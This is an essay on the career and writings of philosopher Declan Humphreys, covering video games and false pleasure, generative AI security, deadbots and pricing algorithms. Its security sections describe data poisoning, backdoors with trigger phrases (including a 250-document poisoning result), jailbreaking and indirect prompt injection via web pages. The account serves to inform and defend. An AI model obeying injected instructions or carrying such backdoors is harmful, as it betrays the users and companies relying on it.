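# The career and work of Declan Humphreys, lecturer in cyber security and ethics

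## Education, media work and a doctorate on video games, to 2018

Declan Humphreys is a philosopher who lectures in cyber security at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland, Australia. He works in applied ethics, which uses moral philosophy to address practical questions, such as how a company should handle its customers' personal data. He started out in the media before moving to philosophy, and wrote his doctorate on video games.

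He grew up in Armidale, a country town in New South Wales, playing video games in the 1990s. According to UniSC's *It's a pleasure*, a feature from April 2026, he volunteered at the local radio station as a teenager and had his own programme, where he played punk songs. Later he moved to Dublin. The feature mentions that he studied radio production there, while his staff profile, UniSC's *Dr Declan Humphreys*, lists an honours degree in media management from Dublin City University. These may well be the same course, since a media degree can include radio work, but UniSC doesn't say so. He then found a job on a women's daytime talk show.

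Humphreys lost that job in the global financial crisis, when Ireland lost about 335,000 jobs, according to UniSC. He had been reading a lot of philosophy out of interest, and with few jobs available, he went home to Australia and took a master's degree in it. He earned both the master's and his later PhD at the University of New England (UNE) in Armidale.

UNE awarded Humphreys a PhD in 2018 for the thesis *Virtue and Video Games: False Pleasure in the Digital Age*. This is the title in UNE's repository and the one to cite, since UNE awarded the degree, but the research profile at UniSC gives it as *Virtue and Video Games, True and False Pleasure in the Digital Age*. The profile dates the PhD 2014–2017. Humphreys presumably finished the text in 2017, since UNE's record has a creation date of 5 October 2017 and a copyright line from the same year. The repository lists the work under Humphreys,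 Walsh and McLean (2018), but Humphreys wrote the thesis, and Adrian Walsh and Lesley McLean supervised it.

### The charge that games are a waste of time

People who call video games a waste of time are usually objecting to the kind of enjoyment players get from them. They think it uses up hours and abilities that the player could have spent on something better, and so should count for little in judging how well the player's life is going. Humphreys told UniSC that calling games a waste of time assumes "a good way to enjoy yourself and a bad way". On this view, any pleasure that isn't of the good, real kind is false.

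Assessing the complaint requires a view of what a good life is, and Humphreys takes his from Aristotle. In the ABC radio programme *Can video games be part of the “good life?”*, Humphreys, Liesegang and Salmond (2026) present *eudaimonia* as a life of flourishing in which a person realises their potential. Pleasure belongs in such a life. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ties each pleasure to the activity it completes, so the worth of the pleasure depends on the worth of the activity. He also denies that happiness consists in amusement, which he compares to rest because people need it to get on with serious things. A critic of gaming could use that passage against games, although it leaves room for an hour or two of play after work.

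Humphreys first set out the argument in print as a doctoral student, in an eight-page book chapter. In *Aristotle Goes to the Arcade*, Humphreys (2016) reads Aristotle as holding that pleasure is central to the good life but that people can be mistaken about which pleasures make it up. A false pleasure, on this reading, is one about which they have made that mistake. Humphreys grants some merit to the charge that video games are a waste of time, but defends the view that some have a role in the pursuit of the good life.

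Humphreys also says in the chapter that people should examine the culture of gaming, and the choice to devote time and faculties to it at all, before they pass moral judgement on the content of particular games. This sets his project apart from the more familiar argument over violent content. Someone could side entirely with the games in that argument and still think that playing them was a poor use of time.

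(The chapter's date also varies. Library catalogues list the collection it opens both as Kuhn and Bhereur-Lagounaris (2016), in *Levelling up*, from Inter-Disciplinary Press in Oxford, and as an e-book from the publisher Brill, Kuhn and Bhéreur-Lagounaris (2019). The e-book is probably why UniSC lists the chapter as Humphreys (2019).)

### Can a pleasure be false?

Unlike beliefs, which are true or false, feelings seem simply to happen. If someone enjoys an evening of Tetris, it is hard to see what would make that enjoyment false.

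Protarchus raises this objection in Plato's *Philebus*, a dialogue about the rival claims of pleasure and knowledge. He defends pleasure, and he accepts that opinions can be false but denies that pleasures can be. When a pleasure comes with a false opinion, he says, we call the opinion false, but "nobody would ever call the actual pleasure false" (trans. Harold North Fowler, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 8*, 1925).

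Socrates first concedes that someone who is pleased on mistaken grounds really is pleased, just as someone who holds a mistaken opinion really does hold an opinion. He therefore looks for the falsity in what the pleasure is about. He compares the soul to a book in which memory and the senses write down opinions, as a scribe would, and a painter then illustrates them. Where the writing is false, the illustration is false too. The book covers the future as well as the past, because people are full of hopes. A man imagines getting a great deal of gold and pictures himself enjoying it immensely. He enjoys the picture now. If the gold never comes, his pleasure is real but rests on something that never will be, and Plato has Socrates call it false for that reason.

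Scholars disagree about how much this proves. Proios, in *A Story of Corruption*, describes the argument as highly controversial. Strohl, in *A Unified Interpretation of the Varieties of False Pleasure in Plato's Philebus*, finds it vexing that Socrates draws a general parallel between belief and pleasure from one particular case, the mistaken anticipation of a future pleasure. Protarchus's objection also keeps some of its force, because one could still say that the man has a false belief about gold and an ordinary pleasure alongside it.

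That reply works best if pleasure is a bare sensation with no content of its own, but this is unsettled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still argue over how much of the simple picture of pleasure to keep, often with reference to theories on which mental states represent things. If the man's pleasure is pleasure *in* the coming gold, and can't be properly described without mentioning the gold, then it can be mistaken.

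Plato gives another case, which does not depend on hopes. Proios explains that when a person feels pleasure and pain together, the pleasure can seem larger and more intense than it is. He interprets this as an error of perception that occurs before any judgement, much as a distant object can look the wrong size before the viewer has formed an opinion about it. On his interpretation, Socrates uses this error to argue against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the good. The bodily pleasures that seem greatest, and so make hedonism most appealing, seem that great partly because they are mixed with pain.

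Calling a pleasure false is different from calling it bad, and the difference matters for video games. After arguing that pleasures can be false, Socrates suggests that they are bad only by being false. In Proios's account, Protarchus replies that if pleasures are bad, it is because of some other great badness that comes with them, and hardly ever because they are false. People who call video games a waste of time move between the two claims without argument. Humphreys connects them with an argument. He holds that some pleasures are essential to the good life, that others can hinder its pursuit, and that some of those that hinder it are false. The chapter's reading of Aristotle supplies the missing step, which is that the mistake lies in taking the pleasure to be part of a good life when it isn't. A reader who agrees with Protarchus could probably accept most of what Humphreys says about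 which games are bad for people and still think "false" is the wrong word for them.

### Four kinds of false pleasure

The most original part of the thesis is a taxonomy of false pleasures, which Humphreys builds from his analysis of Plato and Aristotle. It has four categories: false pleasures of belief, of experience, and of negative consequence, and immoral false pleasures. His abstract names the categories but does not define them. The man and his gold obviously fit under belief, and experience might include the pleasures that look bigger than they are. Judging by their names, the other two categories concern what a pleasure leads to and the moral character of what a person enjoys.

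This invented example, which is based on the names of the categories and is not from the thesis, shows roughly how such a test could run. Suppose a student plays an online shooting game for three hours every night.

Part of his enjoyment may come from believing that he is on his way to a professional career, and he spends the evening happily imagining the prize money. If he has no real chance, that part of his pleasure is false, like that of the man with the gold. His flatmate, who plays the same game for the same three hours but has no such plans, isn't making this mistake.

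For experience, suppose that the game makes him lose for most of the evening and then gives him a win. The win feels enormous, perhaps partly because of the two hours of frustration before it. If so, he is misjudging how good the evening was, even though he has no false belief about his prospects. This is the hardest of the tests to apply, because he has to compare how large a pleasure seems with how large it is, and nobody has a way to measure that.

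Whether gaming has negative consequences is more a matter of fact. The student may be losing sleep and failing his course, or he may be keeping up with friends who have moved away. Ballou (2025), in a review of research on games and mental health, cites studies in which gaming supports positive emotions, builds social ties and helps people cope with stress, as well as work on gaming disorder, a proposed psychological condition. The consequences are unlikely to be the same for all of the world's estimated three billion players, so the student has to look at his own sleep and marks to see how gaming affects him.

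If the student takes pleasure in humiliating weaker players, who are real people at the other end of the connection, it is fairly easy to call that pleasure immoral. Pleasure in shooting at figures on a screen is harder to judge. Church Life Journal's *All Play and No Work Makes Jack a Dull Boy* connects it with a worry in Plato's *Republic* that imitation, if kept up from youth, settles into habit and second nature. The worry is more pressing for games than for novels or films because the player performs the actions. But it concerns the habit's effect on the student's character over time, so it might equally belong under negative consequence. The two categories seem to overlap, at least going by their names.

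The student could fail one of these tests and pass the others, and his flatmate could pass them all while playing the same game. This fits Humphreys's qualified finding that some video games can be false pleasures *in certain circumstances*.

### The Frankfurt School and the thesis's conclusion

Humphreys also considers the possibility that somebody benefits from the mistakes individuals make about pleasure. He draws on the Frankfurt School, a group of twentieth-century German social theorists, including Theodor Adorno, Max Horkheimer and Herbert Marcuse, who sharply criticised mass culture. On Humphreys's reading, they thought that the mass media systematically mislead people about pleasure, and that the resulting mistakes serve a political and social function.

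The approach clearly applies to games. In *One-Dimensional Creativity*, Bulut uses Marcuse to study the people who work at companies that make blockbuster games. They speak fondly of their work as creative and playful, while the big franchises keep producing sequels with much the same genres and stories. Humphreys asks instead about the pleasure of the people who play games.

Humphreys gives the Frankfurt School a limited role. He treats its critiques as useful examples of what false pleasure can do in politics and society, but argues that some of its concerns echo Plato and Aristotle and fit within his four categories. The link with Plato has some independent support. Marcuse wrote about false pleasure, and Proios lists him among the scholars who have noticed that Socrates argues for false pleasures to show indirectly that some pleasures are bad. Still, a taxonomy of mistakes about pleasure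 doesn't by itself explain who gains when millions of people make the same mistake. The Frankfurt theorists were also asking about that, and it is less clear that Plato and Aristotle had already covered it.

Humphreys concludes in the thesis that the idea of false pleasure is important for working out what makes a good life, but that it fails as an argument against all video games, and that some games can help people pursue such a life.

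Rejecting the blanket charge is the easier part, because one good counterexample refutes a claim about all video games, and Humphreys stresses that games differ a great deal from one another. *Games and the Good Life* makes the same point about games in general, arguing that chess, bingo, charades and Minecraft can each contribute to a good life in different ways, some by bringing people together and others by developing a sense of fair play. But a critic can still make the narrower claim about "most games, as most people play them", which one good game does not refute.

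The claim that some games positively help is the more interesting one. It is also harder for Humphreys to defend, because he has adopted Aristotle's standard, by which a game must contribute something to a flourishing life and not just be harmless fun. C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher who writes on games, told *Prospect* that he opens his teaching on the meaning of life by asking whether games are a waste of time, instead of starting at a high level with Aristotle. He uses *The Grasshopper*, a 1978 book in which Bernard Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. By that definition, the pointlessness of the obstacles is part of what makes something a game, so it isn't a fault in itself.

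## Joining the University of the Sunshine Coast and the 2024 paper on generative AI in business

After his doctorate, Humphreys lived in Norway for four years. He came back to Australia during the COVID-19 pandemic and settled on the Sunshine Coast, where, according to UniSC, he got a job with MindSET-do, a university programme that tries to bring more school students into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), especially students from poorer, regional and Indigenous communities. It runs hands-on workshops and trains teachers. The programme has reached more than 200 schools and 12,000 students, according to UniSC's *Increasing participation and achievement in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) education*. Humphreys helped young students learn about technology and programming.

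He moved to lecturing when UniSC had an opening for someone to teach ethics in cyber security. The university gives no date. If he left for Norway soon after finishing his thesis in late 2017, his four years there would have ended around late 2021. He was at UniSC by 30 November 2023, when he and three colleagues submitted a paper listing the university as his affiliation.

In *AI hype as a cyber security risk* (2024), Humphreys, Koay and colleagues argue that companies adopting generative AI have a moral duty to weigh its security risks. The peer-reviewed journal *AI and Ethics* accepted the paper after eleven weeks.

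Humphreys is the philosopher of the four, and his co-authors come from computing and security. Abigail Koay lectures in computer science and, according to UniSC's *Dr Abigail Koay*, works mainly on network security and applied machine learning. Dennis Desmond lectures in cyber security. He spent most of his career in American counterintelligence, including time as an FBI special agent, and his doctorate was on cryptocurrency laundering, according to UniSC's *Dr Dennis Desmond*. Erica Mealy is a senior lecturer in computer science. Her research concerns include AI hype, the de-skilling of workers and over-trust, according to her interview in UniSC's *Coding, teaching, talking tech*, so the paper's themes were probably not Humphreys's alone.

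### Why adoption is a moral question

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content resembling the data it learned from. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text using the probabilities they assign to sequences of words.

Humphreys and his co-authors hold that the purpose of cyber security is to protect people as well as information, because identities and livelihoods now depend on secure systems. A company that holds data about its customers and staff therefore owes them a duty of care. Generative AI adds new ways for that data to leak and for the company to get its facts wrong, so the decision to adopt it falls under the same duty. A company that rushes to adopt it for fear of falling behind competitors risks failing in that duty.

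Most readers will accept the duty of care, but the claim that companies were rushing into generative AI without enough protection is more contestable. For evidence, Humphreys and his co-authors rely on 2023 surveys by IBM and McKinsey. IBM found that 96% of executives expected the adoption of generative AI to make a security breach likely within three years. Only 24% of generative AI projects were to include a security component within the next six months, and 69% of executives put innovation ahead of security. McKinsey found that 53% of organisations saw cyber security as a risk of generative AI, while 38% were working to reduce it.

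The figures suggest that many executives saw the danger and went ahead anyway. But the figures cover what executives expected and planned in 2023, not actual breaches. IBM also sells security services, so it had some interest in the findings.

The paper also describes actual incidents. Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of private data, and a bug in ChatGPT exposed users' chat histories. These accidents support the claim about carelessness better than they support the paper's warnings about attackers.

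### Five principles instead of one theory

To work out what the duty involves, the four use principlism, an approach from medical ethics that judges cases by a short list of principles instead of one general moral theory. Medical ethicists commonly use four principles. In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues adapted them to AI in a framework called AI4People and added a fifth, explicability. Formosa, Wilson and Richards (2021), in *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics*, then worked out what all five mean for computer security. Humphreys and his co-authors combine the two versions, since a company adopting generative AI faces both sets of problems at once. For such a company, the principles come to roughly this:

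- Beneficence: the technology should do people good. What is good for the company's bottom line may not be good for its workers or customers.
- Non-maleficence: the technology should not harm people. In security, harm can follow when private data gets out, when someone tampers with it, or when the people who need it can't reach it.
- Autonomy: people should be able to make informed decisions about the technology in their lives, including what happens to their data. Once a model has learned from someone's data, that person can't withdraw it unless the company deletes the model and trains a new one.
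- Justice: benefits and harms should fall fairly, and people whom a system affects should have a fair chance to challenge it.
- Explicability: people should be able to find out how a system works and who answers for it. If a supplier's model leaks customer records, the blame might lie with the supplier, the company or the employee who was using it.

Humphreys and his co-authors prefer this list because they think general theories such as utilitarianism give guidance but do badly on practical problems. Their example is tracking a hacker through the computers of innocent people.

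Formosa and colleagues make the case more fully. Each of the big theories comes in competing versions, and applying a theory quickly means ignoring the differences between them. The theories can also give conflicting answers, and philosophers haven't agreed on which is best. Even someone who had settled on a theory would need many more steps to get from, say, the dignity of humanity to a decision about hacking back at a foreign attacker. A general theory also doesn't identify which issues matter most in a particular field. Formosa and colleagues concede that none of these problems is fatal.

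The second problem recurs here, because principles can conflict just as theories can. Suppose a company wants to train a support chatbot on its customers' old complaints. The chatbot would help staff and probably future customers, which counts in its favour under beneficence, but the people who complained never agreed to this use of their words. Formosa and colleagues rank none of the five principles above the others and let their weights vary with the context, so the answer depends on good judgement about the case. Humphreys and his co-authors ask whether customers should have to consent to such training, but leave the question open. Much of their discussion of the principles raises questions in this way, which is more helpful to managers who hadn't thought of them than to those already stuck on them.

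Humphreys and his co-authors acknowledge that some people doubt principlism works for AI, and cite Bruschi and Diomede's summary of the objections. One objection is that principles work in medicine because doctors have a long professional tradition, a commitment to public service and ways to enforce their standards. AI developers have much less of this, and research on developers has found that ethical codes make almost no difference to what they do. Another objection is that when principles conflict, developers are left to settle the trade-off themselves, often without the training to do it, and may ignore it.

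The four reply that they are looking at generative AI as a new workplace technology, and that other researchers have already applied ethical principles to such technologies. This partly answers the first objection, because employers have to obey privacy and employment law, so principles addressed to them have more legal backing than principles addressed to programmers. It doesn't answer the second, because a manager with the chatbot problem has to settle the same conflict as a developer would.

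### Four threats and two kinds of misplaced confidence

The paper covers four threats. In data poisoning, someone plants false or slanted material where a model will learn from it, for example to make the model give favourable answers about a certain politician. In training data extraction, an outsider gets a model to reproduce material it learned from. Tests on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a trigger, and then does something the attacker chose. In adversarial prompting, or "jailbreaking", someone words a request so that the model bypasses its own safeguards.

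Staff can make these threats worse in two ways, and distinguishing them is probably the paper's most useful contribution. Overreliance means depending on an AI system's output without questioning it, as when a programmer accepts an assistant's code without checking it. This is risky, since past versions of GitHub's Copilot recommended insecure code. Over-trust means trusting the system to keep sensitive information safe, as Samsung employees did when they pasted sensitive source code into ChatGPT. Samsung moved to ban its use.

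A person can easily do one without the other. The programmer might check every line of the assistant's code and still paste a client's password into the conversation.

Overreliance on AI is related to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when a person would have chosen better alone. Pilots need special training to overcome it. Some researchers hope that systems that explain their decisions will make errors easier to spot, but Humphreys and his co-authors say it is debatable whether explanations reduce overreliance.

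A company might guard against over-trust by building its own model and keeping its data away from outside providers. Humphreys and his co-authors point out that the data would still be at risk from dishonest insiders and accidental leaks. Bloomberg built a model for finance but chose not to release it, partly because it was trained on so much company data.

Humphreys and his co-authors don't always keep to the distinction between overreliance and over-trust. They describe an experiment in their discussion of overreliance in which a compromised model got a user to reveal their real name. By their own definition, this is over-trust, because the user handed over information.

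### The recommendations and the press coverage

The paper ends with five recommendations for companies:

1. Design models securely and ethically, taking account of possible harms and bias, and make their training easy to explain.
2. Collect accurate and representative data by legal means, and consider whether customers should be able to opt in or out.
3. Store data securely, including whatever users type into the system.
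4. Test a model again after retraining it, and keep watching for attacks.
5. Train and support staff, both to prevent overreliance and over-trust and because they may fear that the AI will replace them.

The five recommendations are sensible, but the first, second and fourth mostly concern companies that build or train models, and many companies pay to use someone else's. Humphreys and his co-authors cite a finding that 55% of AI-related failures stem from third-party tools, yet none of the recommendations covers how to choose or check a supplier.

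UniSC publicised the paper as a study in a February 2024 press release, *Corporate race to use AI puts public at risk*, and the trade publication iTnews repeated the word in *University study warns of AI risks*. The paper is a conceptual argument based on a literature review, and its four authors collected no data of their own.

Calling the paper a "study" would hardly matter on its own, since academics use the word loosely. But the release also says the paper found that many companies ignore the potential for hacking, when the evidence for this came from earlier surveys. The release opens with a rush by Australian companies, but the adoption figure in the paper's introduction, nearly 80% of businesses using generative AI or planning to within a year, comes from an IBM study of the United Kingdom.

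### How the security claims have held up

Humphreys and his co-authors introduce the four threats by saying that nobody was yet known to have exploited them maliciously, and that some remained speculative. This was doubtful for jailbreaking even at the time, because earlier in the paper they mention websites devoted to it and criminals offering tailored AI tools to other criminals.

They misdescribe a related threat, indirect prompt injection. They discuss it under backdoors and say that attackers place prompts in a model's *training data*. But the paper they cite, *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), describes attackers putting instructions in a document, such as a web page or an email, that a trained model later reads while doing a task for someone. The model may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Gavish (2026), a security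 engineer at Google, likewise says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack happens while the model is completing a user's query.

Checking training data carefully, as the second recommendation advises, does not prevent an attack through a web page that an assistant opens. Even a company that has never trained a model is exposed. This attack is also easier than the backdoor the paper describes because, as Greshake and colleagues point out, it takes less technical skill and less control over the model.

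By 2026 people were trying this outside the laboratory. Google searched an archive of the public web for known forms of the attack and reported in April that most of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number of the hidden instructions were meant to steal data, and others would have deleted the files on a user's machine. Google judged the malicious ones unsophisticated, but they increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

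In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found hidden instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The sites' own operators had added four-fifths of these instructions. The team also tested 13 models. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and compliance fell to about 1% or less when the models received the page with its structure intact. Most attempts therefore fail, but even a low success rate could be serious for a company whose assistant reads thousands of pages a day.

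Later reports suggest more organised use of indirect prompt injection. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for it. Criminals are not the only users. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud company had sent AI agents prompts that sought local data, as a measure against abuse, and said in December that it would stop. The claim that nobody was known to have exploited these weaknesses is out of date for indirect prompt injection.

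The 2024 paper cites research on data poisoning in which an attacker needed to control only 0.01% of a dataset, at a cost of about US$60. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their percentage of the dataset. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and planted documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

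This makes the paper's warning look too mild, if anything, because a bigger dataset gives less protection than a fixed percentage would imply. The result has limits. Gibberish is a fairly harmless output, further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The result also doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular use, which an ordinary company might well do on its own data.

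The warning about over-trust has the most direct support. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, with unique web links and login credentials planted in them as bait. Third parties opened the links and used the credentials (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers what may be part of the same investigation. Attackers had stolen prompts from three companies that run AI models for others. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to such companies, removed 125 endpoints from the list it offers to customers who want none of their data kept.

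This theft doesn't quite fit any of the paper's four threats. The thieves didn't need to trick a model or tamper with its training, because they could take the prompts from the companies that handled them. An employee who pastes a password into a chatbot is trusting every company that handles the prompt, including some the employer may never have heard of. A recommendation about suppliers would help most here, but the paper doesn't include one.

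## Talks, teaching and public commentary, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, five months after UniSC publicised the paper on business, Humphreys spoke about a more personal use of LLMs at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference in Perth. His subject was deadbots, which are chatbots that imitate a particular person who has died. (Other names include deathbots, griefbots and thanabots.)

To make a deadbot, a developer further trains an LLM on material a dead person left behind, such as text messages, voice messages and emails. The model then answers in something like that person's words and style. Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano, philosophers at Macquarie University, describe the process in *Chatting with the Dead*, published on the Blog of the APA, and note that deadbots are already widely available through services such as Project December.

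### Does a deadbot continue the person?

In *AI Replicas of the Dead* (2024), Humphreys argues that deadbots can be ethical only if they truly continue the dead people they imitate. He draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning that someone in the future carries on your memories, beliefs and attitudes. If Parfit was right, Humphreys says, deadbot services are making real continuations of people. But if Parfit was wrong and the bots are mere replicas, the people who make them are treating someone they loved as a tool for easing their own grief, which Humphreys holds nothing can justify.

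The argument from Parfit seems to be missing a step, because Parfit could be right about what matters in survival even if today's deadbots have very little of it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit defines psychological continuity in terms of direct connections, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a belief. A person on Monday and a person on Tuesday are *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections.

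Parfit doesn't insist on the same body. In his best-known example, a machine on Earth scans a traveller, destroys her body and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy. He thinks this is about as good as ordinary survival, because any cause of psychological continuity will do. So a deadbot's lack of a brain doesn't immediately rule it out.

The threshold of half almost certainly does. A grandmother's emails and texts record a small part of what she remembered and believed, mostly the part she thought worth telling someone. Much of what her deadbot produces comes from the text of millions of strangers used to train the underlying model. It is also unclear whether the bot remembers anything at all. Her diary might preserve some sentences about the summer of 1974, but nobody thinks the diary remembers that summer. To continue her in Parfit's sense, a deadbot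 would need memories and beliefs of its own, not just sentences about hers.

Parfit also calls the copy on Mars a "Replica", but thinks the traveller has lost nothing important. He would therefore not accept the contrast between a continuation and a replica, which the dilemma relies on. He thinks the connections between a person and a copy come in degrees. A future deadbot built from decades of recordings might carry on a little of someone, and the dilemma doesn't obviously allow for that.

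Even if a deadbot did continue the person, the practice might still not be ethical. Fabry and Alfano note that companies sell deadbots by subscription, so how long and how often a customer can talk to one depends on what they can pay. If the bot were the customer's mother, she could speak only while her child kept paying, and her job would be to comfort the child. That seems a clearer case of using a person than anything one could do with a replica. This doesn't refute Humphreys, who claims only that continuity is necessary for deadbots to be ethical, but it makes the continuity side of the dilemma much harder to accept than it first appears.

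### Does a replica wrong the dead?

The other half of the dilemma comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as a means, but always also as ends in themselves. A bus passenger may use the driver to get to work, so long as she doesn't treat him as only a tool. According to Humphreys, people who make deadbots break this rule because they reduce the dead person to a thing that serves their grief and stop respecting "the entire circumstances of the person as a human being".

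If the bot is only a replica, whoever talks to it is using a computer program, not the dead person, so Humphreys needs to explain how she is wronged. The wrong might lie in the use of her messages, which were part of her life and which the developer has used to generate sentences she never wrote.

But people have always used what the dead leave behind. In *Communing with the dead online*, Krueger and Osler (2022) point out that technology has always supported grief, and mention shrines, photos and saved voicemail messages. A widower who replays his wife's last voicemail is also using something of hers to feel better. If Humphreys's objection applies to him too, it is too broad.

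The best reply probably lies in the phrase about a person's entire circumstances. Unlike the voicemail, which leaves the wife as she was, the deadbot attributes new words to her. It is also available at three in the morning and is never tired, annoyed or busy with someone else. A widower who gets used to this may come to want a wife without the parts of her that inconvenienced him. This seems a real moral concern, though it is partly about what happens to him.

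Consent makes the objection harder to sustain. Some people don't want to be "zombified" after death, as Fabry and Alfano put it, but others might ask for a deadbot and even collect and edit the data for it. Fabry and Alfano argue that the bereaved and the companies have a duty to respect such wishes, though other considerations can override it. Humphreys's abstract makes no exception for people who prepare their own deadbots. But if a dying woman prepares one to comfort her children, comforting them is her own goal, and it is hard to see how they use her merely as a means by accepting it.

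Fabry and Alfano also mention a ritual, described by the Confucian philosopher Xunzi about 2,300 years ago, in which mourners interacted with someone who impersonated the dead. The impersonator didn't continue the dead person in Parfit's sense, so Humphreys would seem committed to condemning the ritual as well. He could answer that its purpose was to honour the dead and not only to console the living. But then what matters is how mourners use the imitation, and some might use a deadbot for the same purpose.

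### What a deadbot might do for the bereaved

Krueger and Osler are more hopeful about such chatbots. They think a bot could help some people keep up a bond with the dead by continuing "habits of intimacy", such as talking things over with a partner at the end of the day. They are replying to the philosophers Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben, who worry that people will replace their dead with chatbots. Krueger and Osler consider this less pressing, partly because the bot gives so little back, which they call "thin reciprocity", and partly because they think users treat the conversation as a kind of fiction.

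Humphreys objects to using the dead as instruments of comfort, so showing that deadbots comfort people would not answer him. The point about fiction is a better answer, because a daughter who knows she is playing a sort of game with her father's old messages hasn't replaced him with a machine, any more than she would replace him by writing him a letter.

Fabry and Alfano leave it to future empirical research to find out whether most users keep that distance. They think some bereaved people may at times feel that they are literally talking to the dead, and that others may come to rely too much on the bot as they adjust to life after the loss. The effects will also depend on how the person died, what the relationship was like and how the surrounding culture grieves.

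Research on other chatbots gives some reason for caution. Alvaro (2026) reported in *Chatbots can’t hug* that a study led by Monash University concluded that AI chatbots are no alternative to social interaction and risk leaving young people more isolated. The study was about companions sold as a remedy for loneliness, so it applies to deadbots only by analogy. Someone grieving for a particular person may want something quite different from a teenager with few friends.

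### Pricing algorithms

In October 2024 Humphreys gave a second talk to the same association, this time online and with Harri Munday of UNE. In *Pricing Algorithms*, Munday and Humphreys (2024) look at programs that set prices automatically from real-time data. They say that business researchers have written a good deal about the benefits of these programs, while philosophers have written relatively little about the harms.

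The talk covers two types of pricing. With dynamic pricing, the price moves with conditions such as demand, so a hotel might charge everyone more on the night of a big concert. With personal pricing, two people can see different prices for the same room at the same moment, because the seller has estimated what each will pay.

Here is an example with invented prices. A hotel has two vacant rooms, which cost $100 each to provide. Priya would pay up to $400 for one, and Tom would pay up to $280. If the hotel has to set one price, it does best at $280, where it sells both rooms and makes a profit of $360. (At $400 it would sell only to Priya and make $300.) Now suppose an algorithm estimates from their browsing what each will pay, and offers Priya a room for $390 and Tom one for $270. The hotel makes $460. Tom saves $10, and Priya pays $110 more than she would have, probably without knowing it.

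Munday and Humphreys argue that pricing algorithms make existing market harms worse and also introduce new ones. Their abstract doesn't name the harms, but an existing one could be sellers exploiting a buyer's urgent need, which an algorithm lets them do faster and to far more people. A newer one seems to be the loss of the posted price, which would have told buyers what everyone else was paying.

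Munday and Humphreys then apply John Stuart Mill's harm principle to these harms. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. But he thought society should generally tolerate the harm that a business usually does to its rivals when it wins customers. Munday and Humphreys say that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to make a similar exception for the harms of pricing algorithms.

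That seems reasonable where there is a harm, but in pricing it is often unclear whether there is one. Priya still gets a room for less than it is worth to her, and she is worse off only compared with the single price. Other customers can be better off with personal pricing. If Tom could afford only $180, a hotel with one price would charge $400 and leave him without a room, whereas personal pricing could offer him one for $170. A defender of the algorithm could say that the single price harms him.

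Secrecy is a stronger ground for the objection. Mill tolerated losses from fair competition, but not from fraud. A hotel that lets Priya believe she is seeing the ordinary price hasn't necessarily committed fraud, but it is relying on her ignorance, and it may well have used her own data to do so. It would be fair to ask the hotel to justify itself.

### Teaching

Humphreys is a Lecturer in Cyber Security in UniSC's School of Science, Technology and Engineering, and he coordinates the university's course on ethics in cyber security. According to UniSC, he has developed the course since taking it over to cover state surveillance, spyware, malware and hacking. His UniSC profile also lists the policing of cyber crime, disinformation, ethical design and corporate responsibility.

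UniSC's course page for *SEC302 Ethics in Cyber Security* describes the content in more professional terms. Students study how specialists should behave, compare ethical frameworks for making decisions, and learn to recognise and manage conflicts of interest. They must first take one of two other courses, in computer science or security, so most presumably arrive with some technical training and little or no philosophy.

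Humphreys thinks the course matters because people in technology "are used to dealing in ones and zeros", as he told UniSC, and don't often encounter the grey areas of ethics. He says many students are unsure at first but begin to see how relevant the subject is within a few weeks, and that the feedback by the end is really positive, though this is his account of his own course.

UniSC's feature says he also pitched for the university to start teaching the ethics of AI, and that he was already following the field when OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT, which it did in November 2022. By early 2023, his UniSC colleague and co-author Erica Mealy had spent more than 20 years researching and teaching AI and ethics. UniSC's business course *DIG301 Artificial Intelligence Implications for Organisations in the Digital Age* also covers the ethics of AI, but the university doesn't connect it with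 Humphreys.

His profile also lists artificial intelligence, ethical design and the ethics of technology as teaching subjects. He has also taught moral philosophy, media, communications and medical ethics. His medical ethics teaching may help explain why the 2024 paper uses principlism.

He offers honours and research students projects on ethics in AI development, AI and disinformation, AI modelling for practical moral decisions, and cyber security for charities and other non-profits. The last topic is practical because a small charity may hold sensitive records about the people it helps but be unable to afford a security team.

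Humphreys is a member of the Australasian Association of Philosophy and an Associate Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a British body that accredits university teachers. Associate Fellow is the first of its four grades.

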